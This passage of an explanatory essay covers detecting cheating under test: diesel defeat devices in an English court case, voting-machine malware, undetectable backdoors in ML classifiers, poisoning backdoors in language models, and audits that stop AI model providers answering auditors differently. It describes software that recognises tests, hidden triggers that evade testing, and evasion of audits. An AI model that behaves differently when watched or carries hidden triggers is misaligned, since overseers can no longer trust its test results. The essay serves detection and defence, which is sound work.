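The Mercedes device controlled the target temperature of the engine coolant, and the company had removed it with a software update by December 2015. The owners established its purpose, but the evidence did not establish that it made the emission controls less effective. The evidence did establish that the Renault and Nissan cut-offs made the controls less effective, but the owners did not establish their purpose. A tester with a PEMS might therefore have found these two lawful devices and missed the unlawful Mercedes one.

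The judgment also gave owners a right to sue manufacturers directly for damages over a prohibited device. The court did not decide whether such a device breaches the contract of sale, which would need more evidence. According to Clifford Chance, Mercedes, Stellantis (Peugeot-Citroën's parent company) and the owners were all considering appeals in July 2026. The court had scheduled a further trial on compensation for October 2026.

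### Why reading the settings was not enough

Cockerill expected appeals, so she also worked out what would follow if her definition were wrong and the owners only had to prove reduced effectiveness. This part of the judgment matters most for testing because it deals with how to show that one particular setting raised a car's NOx.

The owners hoped to prove much of their case from the cars' settings, where their experts could see when the software reduced exhaust recirculation. They argued that measurements were unnecessary because less recirculation means more NOx.

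Experts on both sides agreed that cutting exhaust gas recirculation raises NOx if everything else stays the same, but in an engine it rarely does. When the engine works harder, its exhaust contains less oxygen and more carbon dioxide and water vapour, so each litre of recirculated gas cools combustion more. A smaller share of recirculated gas can then suppress NOx as well as a larger share did before. In some of the trial's tests, cutting recirculation had no meaningful effect on NOx.

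A car may also have a second emission control system that takes over when the first is reduced. If the software reduces exhaust recirculation just as the urea catalyst becomes hot enough to work, the change looks bad in the settings but may not increase tailpipe emissions. Urea dosing is just as hard to judge from the settings. The catalyst stores ammonia from earlier doses and uses it to clean the exhaust, so a pause in dosing need not reduce the cleaning, and dosing a catalyst already full of ammonia only sends ammonia out of the tailpipe.

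The owners, for example, had alleged from the settings alone that two functions involving swirl flaps and glow plugs were defeat devices. They dropped both allegations after tests showed no reduction in effectiveness. Cockerill concluded that allegations based only on desk analysis would often fail, but that desk analysis could support a case that also had test results.

### Why testing was not enough either

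Test results were also hard to interpret. Even on a dynamometer, identical runs could vary by up to 10 per cent either way, and a laboratory once ran a test with the bonnet open. The sample cars were old, and emission controls deteriorate. All but one of the standard tests on the older Peugeot-Citroën models exceeded the legal limit, so those tests could not serve as examples of a pass.

The regulation sets no minimum size for a reduction in effectiveness, and Cockerill declined to set one. But the owners still had to show that a reduction was more likely than not, and she was not always satisfied that they had when the difference was about 10 per cent or less.

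The larger problem was what to compare. The parties proposed several methods, and each of them breaks down somewhere.

The most natural test is to run the car with the suspected function on and then off. This works well in a laboratory if the function is active there. But if it acts only below 10 °C, switching it off during the official test at 23 °C changes nothing. On a cold road the function would be active, but traffic, wind and other conditions also affect NOx, so its effect would be harder to isolate.

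Several manufacturers preferred to ask whether the car would still pass the official test with its road settings. Suppose a car emits 40 mg/km of NOx in the test, and would emit 70 in the same test with its road settings. The limit is 80, so by this method there is no reduction in effectiveness, although NOx has risen by three-quarters. The owners objected that this method covers only what happens in the test, while the law is concerned with what happens outside it.

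Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën also argued for comparing road emissions with the legal limit multiplied by a conformity factor, to allow for harsher conditions. Regulators use such multiples to pick out suspicious cars for investigation. However, the regulation for these cars contains no such factor, and a high emissions total does not show which setting is responsible.

For urea systems, the same two manufacturers proposed counting the NOx that the catalyst removes per kilometre. On this view, a catalyst that removes at least as much on the road as in the test is no less effective. An example with made-up figures shows the difficulty:

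| | Official test | Steep road |
|---|---|---|
| NOx leaving the engine (mg/km) | 300 | 900 |
| NOx removed by the catalyst (mg/km) | 225 | 225 |
| NOx leaving the tailpipe (mg/km) | 75 | 675 |
| Share removed | 75% | 25% |

The amount removed is the same, yet the car emits nine times as much. The test also sets a low standard, because the catalyst is warming up for much of the test. Cockerill rejected this method and thought the share removed was a much better measure. But that share also changes as the catalyst warms up, so comparing it between two drives is fair only if the drives are very similar.

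One of the owners' experts tried to avoid such problems by cutting the drives into short slices and comparing similar slices from the test and from other drives. But measurement errors that average out over 20 minutes can dominate a measurement lasting a few seconds. It is also doubtful that the law intended such a comparison, since the official test collects the exhaust in a bag and produces only an average.

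Cockerill rejected as unenforceable Renault's argument that NOx should not be assessed on its own. Renault said that emission controls become less effective only if they work less well overall, so lower soot or fuel consumption could make up for higher NOx. This makes some engineering sense, because exhaust gas recirculation trades NOx against soot and fuel consumption. But the law sets a separate limit for each pollutant, and Renault could not say how to weigh them against one another.

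She ended up with two "least worst" options, the multiple of the legal limit and the share of NOx removed. The experts had far more than black-box access, since they could read the settings and switch functions off. An outsider with a PEMS can show that a car emits too much, but would find it even harder than the experts did to identify which setting was responsible.

### How the claims would have fared on a wider definition

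Most of the allegations would have failed even on a broader reading, according to the High Court's summary of its judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). But more would have succeeded than under the purpose-based definition, including at least one against each lead manufacturer.

Some would have failed for lack of proof, and others because the device operated only outside normal driving conditions. The owners argued that normal conditions ran from −15 to 40 °C. Cockerill set the range for these cars at 3 to 30 °C and altitudes up to about 600 metres. She took "normal" to mean common and regularly encountered, and also excluded some conditions that were not plainly abnormal.

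The lower temperature is open to argument. According to one set of figures before the court, 97 per cent of European driving takes place between 0 and 30 °C, which suggests that colder driving is rare. Yet about 70 per cent of people in the EU experience temperatures below freezing on more than 35 days a year, and a driver in Munich would probably consider a frosty morning normal. Testers who want their results to stand up in court should therefore include plenty of drives in mild weather, even if emissions are worst in the cold.

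### The same car under other laws

The EU's Court of Justice has taken a stricter view. In *CLCV* (2020), it considered a device that detected the approval test and improved the emission controls while the test ran. It held that a manufacturer can justify such a device only by an immediate risk of damage that makes the car dangerous to drive, not by the need to prevent the engine from clogging up or ageing. The ruling came before the end of the Brexit transition, so it bound the English court.

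The second ruling, *GSMB Invest* in 2022, concerned a "thermal window", a range of temperatures within which the emission controls work fully. The Volkswagen had received a software update after the scandal, and its exhaust recirculation was fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C. The court treated the window as a defeat device, even though ordinary driving would often fall within it and nothing suggested that the software was detecting a test. Cockerill was free to depart from this ruling and did, partly because the European judges lacked detailed expert evidence about how engines work.

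| Question | EU Court of Justice | English High Court |
|---|---|---|
| Must the device respond to the test or its boundary? | no | yes |
| Is protecting the engine enough to justify it? | no, safe operation must require it too | yes, if the risk of damage is immediate and hazardous |
| Can a manufacturer justify a device that is active for most of the year? | no | yes |
| Does another technical solution rule out the excuse, whatever it costs? | yes | not automatically |

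The same measurements from identical cars could therefore prove a violation in Germany but very little in England. In both countries, once someone has shown that a device is a defeat device, the manufacturer has to justify it. This seems fair, since the manufacturer knows why it chose the settings.

American law requires manufacturers to explain their emission controls much earlier, when they apply for approval. The application must list every auxiliary emission control device, state what each one senses, and justify any that makes the emission controls less effective. Omitting a device is itself a violation. EPA's 2015 notice to Volkswagen relied on both this rule and the ban on defeat devices. In January 2017, EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight auxiliary devices in about 104,000 vehicles, while it was still investigating whether any were defeat devices.

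The rule helps black-box testers. If emissions jump at a certain temperature, the regulator can check whether the manufacturer declared a device that acts at that temperature. If it did not, the regulator has a case without proving intent. After the scandal, the EU introduced a similar duty to document and justify auxiliary strategies, but it came too late for most of the cars in the English case.

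Its next standard, Euro 7, applies to new car models from late November 2026 and replaces the term "defeat device" with "manipulation device". Cockerill saw the new name as support for her view that the law had always been aimed at cheating. But the new definition depends largely on results. It covers any element of design that makes a vehicle break the rules in ordinary driving while appearing to comply when tested. A tester could measure both behaviours with a PEMS and a dynamometer, but would then have to show that the design caused them.

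## How many tests are needed, and what no number of tests can show

A tester has to find a switch before anyone can argue in court about what it is for. The time needed to find it depends mostly on p, the probability that a single test exposes it.

### The detection formula

A test misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If n tests are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

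```
chance that at least one test exposes the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

A tester who wants a 95 per cent chance of success needs (1 − p)^n to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

The shortcut works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a fault that appears in one test in a hundred, about 300 tests therefore give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

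By the same arithmetic, a tester who runs 300 tests without seeing a fault can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is no more than about 1 per cent, so the fault could still appear once in every thousand tests.

The value of p depends on the measurement as well as the trigger. Suppose a switch is active on half of all drives, but the extra NOx stands out from ordinary variation on only 60 per cent of those. Then p is 0.3, and the tester needs nine drives. The tests also have to be independent. Ten drives on one warm afternoon provide little more evidence than one drive if the switch responds to cold.

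### Frequent cheats and rare triggers

Take a device that misbehaves in half of ordinary use, and assume that the excess is easy to measure. Five realistic drives have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. (The shortcut gives six, because p is too large here for it to be exact.)

The maker can lower that chance only by cheating less. If a regulator always makes five drives and the maker wants an even chance of escaping detection, the cheat can run on only 13 per cent of drives, and the maker gives up about three-quarters of the gain. If the regulator makes 50 drives, the cheat can run on only 1.4 per cent. The tester has the advantage because the maker profits from the same ordinary driving that the tester samples.

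A trigger might need 20 independent conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance of being met in a random test, such as the clock showing an odd minute or the outside temperature being an even number of degrees. The chance that a random test meets all of them is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, so a 95 per cent chance of detection takes about 3.1 million tests. At 20 minutes each, those tests would take nearly 120 years of continuous driving.

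A tester who can send a program a thousand queries a second would finish in less than an hour. But each further condition doubles the tester's work, while the saboteur only has to add one more line of code. At the same rate, testing for 40 conditions would take over a century. The saboteur doesn't have to wait, because they know the conditions and can set them up on purpose. Guided search helps the tester only if the program's results get worse as the inputs get closer to the trigger.

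### When the software recognises the test

The p in the formula is the chance of exposing the fault in a test, which can be much lower than the chance of meeting it in use:

```
p in tests = p in use × chance that the software mistakes a test for use
```

If a cheat runs in half of ordinary use but the software classifies only 1 per cent of tests as ordinary use, p, the chance that a single test triggers the cheat, falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The tester then needs about 600 tests instead of five. Volkswagen's software was designed to recognise the official cycle every time, so p was zero and no number of repetitions would have revealed the cheat. Making tests more like ordinary use can therefore achieve far more than adding tests.

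### Testing voting machines

Certified voting equipment combines these problems. A ballot-marking device shows the contests on a touchscreen and prints the voter's choices on a paper ballot, which a scanner then counts. These devices help people who cannot easily mark paper by hand, but some American jurisdictions, including Georgia and Los Angeles County, bought them for all in-person voters. Malware could make a device print a vote for a candidate the voter did not choose. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues point out in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* that an audit after the election cannot detect this, because the paper ballot itself is wrong.

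Before an election, officials run "logic and accuracy" tests on voting machines, entering known votes and checking the results. But malware can read the machine's clock and behave properly until polling day. *No Simple Answers* (2022), a primer on these machines from the Center for Democracy & Technology, compares this with Volkswagen's defeat device. The tests can still stop a weaker attacker who manages to alter only the ballot definitions or settings, according to *Logic and Accuracy Testing* (2022), a review of practice in all 50 states.

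Officials could also use parallel or live testing, in which testers vote on the machines on polling day, check the printouts and keep them out of the ballot box. Stark and Xie (2019) argue in *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* that this cannot protect elections either. They later revised the paper and retitled it *They may look and look, yet not see*.

They assume that the attacker wants to change the result of at least one contest without anyone noticing, and knows the auditors' testing strategy, which may include random choices. The attacker also has each machine's history and accurate data on how people have voted, including how quickly and with which settings. Malware could have collected this in earlier elections. The auditors generally lack such data on voters because they must obey the law and cannot watch people vote. They also do not know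 which contest is under attack, and must avoid both false alarms and missed attacks.

Stark and Xie assume a very capable attacker, such as a foreign state. They justify this by arguing that tests good enough to catch such an attacker would also catch bugs and configuration errors.

### How many ballots to check

If malware alters 1 per cent of votes at random, the formula gives about 300 tests. One machine handles only about 140 voters a day, so nobody could run that many tests on it and also let people vote on it. Officials could spread the tests over many machines if they knew they all ran identical software, but they have no guarantee of that.

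An attacker may need to alter fewer than 1 per cent of votes. In the median jurisdiction, 4,470 people voted in 2020. Switching 23 of their votes from one candidate to another could change the margin by 46 votes, or just over one percentage point. Stark and Xie calculate that if auditors could check real voters' printouts against what the voters had chosen, they would have to check 546, or about one in eight, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 23. The basic formula gives 581 because it allows for checking the same printout twice.

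Stark and Xie also claim that, even with a perfect model of voter behaviour, auditors would need more tests than most jurisdictions have voters. At a margin of 1 per cent, their formula does not support this, because it gives about 600 tests whatever the turnout. In the median jurisdiction, the claim would hold only for margins below about 0.13 per cent.

Their stronger argument is about which tests to run. Auditors cannot watch people vote, so they have to make up test votes. Malware can respond not only to the candidates chosen but also to the time of day, the language, the text size, the use of audio, the speed of each selection and whether the voter changed their mind. An attacker could, for example, program it to alter votes only when someone uses the audio version around midday. Stark and Xie count 6.14 million possible combinations with three contests and very coarse categories, and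 about 3.4 × 10^48 with 20 contests and finer categories.

Auditors who chose combinations at random would almost never test the affected ones, so they would have to imitate real voters, using a model of how often people vote in each way. That model may have gaps. If it gives zero frequency to kinds of interaction that make up 5 per cent of real voting, auditors who follow it will never try them. An attacker who alters only those votes can then move a margin by ten percentage points, however many tests the auditors run.

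To guarantee a 95 per cent chance of catching an attack of that size, the auditors would first have to observe at least 1.08 million voters in detail. That is more than the turnout in 99.7 per cent of American jurisdictions, and observing voters so closely would destroy ballot secrecy.

This figure is the worst case over all possible patterns of voting. It treats the 6.14 million combinations as unrelated, as if auditors could learn nothing about people who vote in large print at eleven o'clock by watching those who do so at ten. Real behaviour is surely more regular, and auditors who modelled those regularities would need far fewer observations. But an attacker could exploit any regularity that the auditors wrongly assumed.

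### The case for live testing

Wallach (2019) defends live testing in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, which responds to two earlier drafts by Stark and does not address the later revisions. He proposes modeling a "random voter" from past ballots, machine logs and usability experiments, and considers this a tractable engineering problem.

One of Stark's drafts used an election with 2,800 ballots, 14 of them altered, in which auditors would have to check 539. Wallach accepts the calculation but calls the example "cherry-picked". The number of tests depends on the share of votes altered and hardly at all on turnout, so a similar number would be enough for an election with a million voters. Harris County, Texas, counted about 1.2 million votes in November 2018. About 500 tests would have had a 99 per cent chance of exposing malware that altered 1 per cent of those votes, and Wallach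 estimates that 104 trained auditors could run about that many during early voting and on election day.

He concedes that small contests are harder to protect. About 9,000 people voted on local propositions in the city of Baytown, also in Harris County. If malware altered 2,000 of those votes, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that it also altered at least one of 300 tests spread over the county. If a closer contest required altering only 400 votes, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

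By the formula, the auditors would need about 9,000 county-wide tests for a 95 per cent chance of catching the smaller attack. If they knew Baytown was the target, 66 tests there would be enough. Wallach suggests sending more auditors wherever a local contest is hotly disputed or an unusual number of voters ask for a replacement ballot. This would help against an attacker who chose an obvious target. Wallach also points out that the attacker has to commit to a plan first, while officials can adjust theirs until election day.

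He also describes a trigger that testing would almost certainly miss because no sensible test would contain it, such as a write-in vote for an obscure name. But accomplices would have to enter the name during the real election, which increases the risk that somebody will reveal the plot.

A few hundred live tests could protect a county-wide contest in a large county against fairly indiscriminate malware. They offer much less protection in small contests or against more selective malware. Stark and Xie knew of no jurisdiction that had done this kind of testing.

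### Waiting for voters to complain

Officials could also count how many voters reject their printout and ask to start again. Stark and Xie calculate how many people would have to vote for this to work, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of missing an attack that changed the result. They assume that 1 per cent of voters ask for a replacement even when the machines are sound:

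| Margin of victory | Voters needed if 7% notice an altered vote | Voters needed if 25% notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 893,176 | 71,911 |
| 2% | 225,706 | 18,667 |
| 5% | 37,245 | 3,274 |

The numbers are large because tampering may add few replacement requests compared with the variation expected by chance. Among 100,000 voters, about 1,000 would ask for a replacement ballot even without tampering, and chance alone would commonly move that total by 30 or so. Overturning a 1 per cent margin takes 500 altered votes, and if 7 per cent of those voters noticed, there would be only 35 extra requests.

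Wallach is more optimistic about voters. He cites experiments with an older kind of voting machine in which a third to a half of participants noticed that the screen had changed their choices. He calculates that, with 200,000 ballots and only 10 per cent of affected voters noticing, malware could shift a margin by at most 0.74 percentage points before the number of requests became suspicious. But his threshold limits only false alarms, so malware that caused just enough extra requests to reach it would still go undetected about half the time.

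An attacker could also target voters who are unlikely to notice, such as blind people, who are among those the machines are meant to help but who often cannot check the printout.

If testers catch a machine altering votes, nobody can reconstruct how earlier voters meant to vote, so the only remedy may be a new election. Stark and Xie conclude that most people should mark their ballots by hand.

### Questions that finite testing cannot settle

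The formula at least promises that enough tests will find any fault that has some chance of appearing. For some properties, no finite number of tests can give an answer either way. Biewer and colleagues show this in the 2019 paper on doping tests with a simple requirement for a system whose outputs can vary from run to run:

```
for every input i, the system is able to produce the output i
```

Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and a tester enters 7 and gets 7 back. The system has met the requirement for 7, but infinitely many numbers remain untested, so the tester cannot confirm the requirement for all of them. Entering 8 a thousand times without getting 8 back would not refute it either, because a later attempt might succeed, just as repeated jams could not prove that the printer would never print.

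The difficulty comes from combining "for every" with "is able to". One bad output disproves the claim that every output is good, and one example proves that the system can produce a particular output. But no example or counterexample can settle a requirement that combines the two kinds of claim. The lower half of robust cleanness is such a requirement, because it says a product must be able to do something similar on nearby inputs.

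A contract can avoid part of the problem by setting a minimum probability instead of requiring only that something be possible. If it required a printer to have at least a 10 per cent chance of printing on each attempt with a rival cartridge, and attempts were independent, 29 failures in a row would be good evidence of a violation. A printer that met the requirement would have less than a 5 per cent chance of failing that many times in a row. This is statistical evidence, not proof, but regulators accept such evidence in many other fields.

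Memory creates a similar limit even when the same history of inputs always gives the same output. A tester could try all 20,000 possible throttle readings on the toy emission controller if it responds only to the current reading, but there are about 10^43 possible sequences if it responds to the last ten. If a controller counts its runs and misbehaves from the millionth onwards, testing the first 999,999 runs will not reveal it.

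### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove a different kind of limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They study classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to accept or reject. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester who can only send queries can tell the altered model from the original. Even a tester who could query both models would have only a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ.

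Here, a tester is "efficient" if their computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the attacker's secret key, such as its square or cube. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can efficiently forge without the secret key. Nobody has proved this, but much of internet security depends on it.

The result covers every efficient way of choosing queries, including guided search and queries that depend on earlier answers. It therefore rules out a general black-box test that could certify any classifier from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. In the detection formula, p is so small that no practical increase in n would help. If p were 1 in 2^128, a typical security level in cryptography, a 95 per cent chance of detection would take about 10^39 random tests.

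But the theorem shows only that such backdoors can exist. A less careful attacker may leave one that an ordinary search would find. The theorem also does not apply to a commercial cheat like Volkswagen's, because a model that often misbehaves on ordinary inputs differs from the original on inputs that a tester can easily try. And if someone uses the backdoor and the system keeps a record of its inputs, an investigator may recover the input that testing could not find.

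Examining the model's internals might also help, because the general result covers only testers who cannot examine them. The same paper proves that some backdoors stay undetectable even to someone with the full model and its training data, but it proves this only for particular training methods.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible with black-box access alone. Its methods draw on random self-reducibility, a property of some functions that lets a user work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

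Suppose, for example, that a program should multiply a number from 0 to 99 by three and keep the last two digits, but a saboteur has made it give a wrong answer for 42. A user who wants the answer for 42 picks a random number, say 17, and runs the program on 17 and on 42 + 17 = 59. The program correctly returns 51 and 77. Subtracting gives 26, the right answer for 42, since 3 × 42 = 126.

The user never asked about 42 and does not need to know that anything was wrong with it. The method fails only if one of the two questions is 42, which is true for two of the 100 possible random numbers. Repeating the method a few times and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

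This method works best when the trigger is rare, which is when detection is hardest. If the program were wrong for half of all numbers, the two answers would often be wrong as well, but a few ordinary tests would already have exposed the fault. However, the method requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Multiplication has such a pattern, but nobody has shown that the correct answers to most everyday questions do.

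Kaneko (2026) describes another limit on the threat in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. He considers an attacker who installs a backdoor only by poisoning, which here means adding examples to a model's training data that teach it to respond to a trigger. If the model can learn the rule for recognising the trigger from a thousand labelled examples, a defender with a thousand such examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning will not work.

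Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret behind the trigger was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance level when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

Kaneko's result assumes a defender who can see inside the model and already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. It concerns working out the full rule from those examples, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who build the rule into the model in other ways, such as tampering with the randomness used in training or writing the parameters directly. A manufacturer can do both with its own product, so the result offers little reassurance when the manufacturer is the suspect.

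## Tests that the tested party cannot single out

Repeating a test does not help if the software detects it every time. The tester can instead make the test look like ordinary use, as car regulators have mostly tried to do. Auditors of machine-learning services often cannot do this, because every query passes through the provider's computers. They look for ways to ensure that a provider leaves evidence if it answers them differently from other users.

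### Secret driving cycles

EPA tried to make its tests more realistic by adding official driving cycles, going from one in 1972 to five when the Volkswagen scandal broke. The five included one with the air conditioning on, one with hard acceleration and one at −7 °C. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) reports that the agency relied completely on these cycles when it checked manufacturers' results. All five were public, so Volkswagen's engineers could store them in the software.

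A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers to expect extra tests, in a letter from the head of its compliance division (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). The agency said it might drive any car in any way that could reasonably be expected in normal use, to look for defeat devices. It would not say which tests it planned, and EPA official Christopher Grundler said manufacturers "don't need to know," according to Good Morning America.

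A maker who does not know the speed profile cannot store it in the software to recognize the test. To avoid detection, the software would have to keep emissions low in any conditions EPA might choose. Those conditions cover most ordinary driving, so the maker would gain very little by cheating.

Even when the cycle is secret, a car's software could recognize a dynamometer test because the car stays in place and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's later Passats could detect the lack of steering. EPA's "special testing" therefore also includes drives on the road with portable instruments. A secret cycle could also leak. Manufacturers supply the cars that EPA tests before approval, and a car returned with a record of the drive in its memory could reveal the cycle. Generating a new cycle at random for each test would avoid this problem. EPA could even publish the rules for generating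 cycles, as long as nobody could predict the next one.

The EPA Office of Inspector General judged the new tests effective, partly because they had exposed other manufacturers, including Fiat Chrysler. Special testing therefore catches some defeat devices, but nobody can tell how many it misses.

### Europe's published screening tests

In January 2017 the European Commission issued guidance on finding defeat devices. The guidance was not binding and drew on a protocol from the Commission and its Joint Research Centre, according to Agence Europe's *Commission guidelines on vehicle emissions to help fight fraudulent practices by manufacturers*. WardsAuto reported that the guidance directed national authorities to conditions such as hot starts, temperature windows and timers.

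This kind of screening keeps most of the official test and changes one condition. The ICCT (2021) ran laboratory tests at lower temperatures and with hot engines, some of which had been idling and others switched off for various lengths of time. Restarting a hot engine can expose a timer like the Fiat 500X's.

Publishing the list of test conditions forces a cheating car to run cleanly in more conditions, but also tells carmakers which ones. The list should therefore work best on cars designed before it appeared. Yet Transport & Environment's *EU 'defeat device' guidelines leave governments with no excuses* complained that the guidance did not apply retroactively, and so did nothing about the millions of polluting cars already sold. In a later draft annex on manipulation devices, the new legal term, the European Commission tells market surveillance authorities to use dedicated screening tests.

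### Buying the product like anyone else

Unpredictable test conditions do not help if the maker has prepared the sample. EPA can require manufacturers to hand over production vehicles, as Bunker reminded them by letter, but the manufacturer then knows which vehicle the agency will test. A tester who buys from a shop without saying why gets the same product as other customers. Buying cars this way would have defeated Daihatsu's use of special door linings, and undercover purchases exposed the Californian fuel pumps that were accurate only when inspectors identified themselves.

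EPA tests cars that belong to private owners, which is close to buying them anonymously. Manufacturers must also run such tests, at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles, and report the results. But neither anonymous purchase nor testing owners' cars exposes a switch like Volkswagen's, which was in every car, unless the tester also varies the test conditions. A product that connects to the internet might also send its maker data showing that it has been set up in a testing laboratory.

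### When the provider sees every question

A company that runs a machine-learning model on its own servers can compare each audit query with earlier ones and look at the account that sent it before deciding what to return. Regulators also usually have to announce an audit in advance.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced the systematic checks that would have removed scams in general.

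The researchers consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. They measure its fairness by the demographic parity gap d, which is the share of one group that gets a yes minus the share of the other. If 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women get loans, the gap is 0.15. The auditor sends n queries and passes the model if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε.

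A dishonest provider leaves the model alone and changes some of the answers it sends to the auditor. Godinot and colleagues prove that it has to change at least this many:

```
m = (d − ε) × n_min, rounded up
```

Here n_min is the number of people in the smaller group. With 400 queries divided equally between two groups, a provider whose gap is 0.01 too large can pass by changing two answers.

Unequal groups make cheating easier. Suppose the gap between two groups' rates is 10 percentage points too large. With 200 people in each group, the provider has to change 20 answers. If one group has 40 people and the other 360, changing four answers in the smaller group is enough, because each one moves that group's rate by 2.5 percentage points. An auditor who samples a minority in proportion to its share of the population therefore makes discrimination against it easier to hide.

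### Planting questions with known answers

The auditor can mix in canaries, which are queries whose answers the auditor already knows. If the provider changes one of these, the auditor catches it. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of this as:

```
chance of catching the provider = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k
```

- n is the number of queries in the audit.
- m is the number of queries whose answers the provider changes.
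- k is the number of canaries.
- q is the probability that the provider cannot tell a canary in the audit from the other queries.

The ordinary detection formula applies, with each canary counting as one test. If the provider changes 50 answers in an audit of 1,000 queries, and each canary has a 90 per cent chance of going unrecognised, a single canary exposes the provider with probability 0.9 × 50/1,000 = 0.045. The probability that 20 canaries all fail to do so is 0.955^20, or about 0.40, so the chance of detection is about 0.60. Raising it to 95 per cent would take 66 canaries.

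The formula also shows that canaries help little against small changes. With the same q, 20 canaries would have a 9 per cent chance of detecting the provider that needed to change only two answers out of 400.

Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers from crowdworkers or from the provider's public service. Crowdworkers can supply the right answers, but even an honest provider's model makes mistakes. In one of the paper's experiments, the model was right only about two-thirds of the time, so a wrong answer to a canary would prove nothing. Answers that an auditor collects beforehand as an ordinary customer are much better evidence, because they show what the provider's service gives other customers. Even then, the answers may differ because the provider has updated its model in between, or because the model does not always answer the same query the same way.

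### Hiding the audit in a longer list

Godinot and colleagues also propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider never learns which answers the auditor reads. They call their protocol R²esPIR. It works like this:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of candidate queries.
2. The provider answers every query on the list and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to the table without revealing the contents.
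3. The auditor picks a random sample from the list and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the sample and compares it with the tolerance.

Private information retrieval relies on encryption that lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Suppose the table holds four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 in encrypted form, which all look equally random to the provider. The provider multiplies each by the matching answer and adds up the results:

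```
0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1
```

The total is still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it. The provider has used every answer in the table, so it cannot tell which one the auditor wanted. The digest lets the auditor check that the provider has not altered the table since committing to it.

Retrieving an answer takes little time and data. Fetching one answer from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of traffic. With an 8-gibibyte table, it took 3.6 seconds and about 2.4 mebibytes. These times exclude preparing the table, and the provider also has to run its model on the whole list.

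### How much harder the hidden list makes cheating

The provider can still change answers, but it now has to make the whole list look fair enough for a random sample to pass. It also needs a safety margin, since an unlucky sample might show a larger gap than the list does. If r is the risk of failing that the provider accepts, and N_min is the size of the smaller group on the whole list, Godinot and colleagues show that this many changes are enough:

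```
m = (d − ε + margin) × N_min, rounded up
margin = √(2 × ln(4/r) / n_min)
```

In one example, the list has 2,000 queries and the sample has 400, both split equally between the groups, and the gap is 0.10 too large. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, the provider needs a margin of 0.21 and must change 310 answers, or 15.5 per cent of the list. In an ordinary audit of the same 400 queries, it would change 20 answers, or 5 per cent. With five canaries and a q of 0.8, the chance of catching the provider is 18 per cent in the ordinary audit and 48 per cent with the longer list.

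This improvement comes from the margin, which makes a cautious provider change a larger share of the answers. The longer list does not cause it by itself, because a canary is equally likely to expose a provider that changes 5 per cent of 400 answers and one that changes 5 per cent of 2,000. But the theorem gives a number of changes that is sufficient for passing, and the researchers write as if the provider could not manage with fewer. A provider that accepts a roughly even chance of passing needs no margin. It could change 100 of the 2,000 answers, again 5 per cent, and canaries would be no more likely to catch it than in the ordinary audit.

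The experiments have the same weakness. The researchers trained models on data about credit card defaults, on COMPAS, a set of records from an American tool for predicting reoffending, and on HateDay, a collection of tweets. They then calculated how many answers a provider would change to hide half of its gap. These are four of the seven comparisons, with 50 canaries each:

| Data and groups | People in the smaller group | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Caught, ordinary | Caught, oblivious |
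|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 34% | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 19% | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 40% | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| HateDay, language | 8% | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

In all seven, the margin from the formula is larger than the tolerance, so the provider could not reach its target even by removing the whole gap. The researchers assumed that it would remove the whole gap anyway, whereas an ordinary audit required removing only half. That assumption roughly doubles the share of changed answers.

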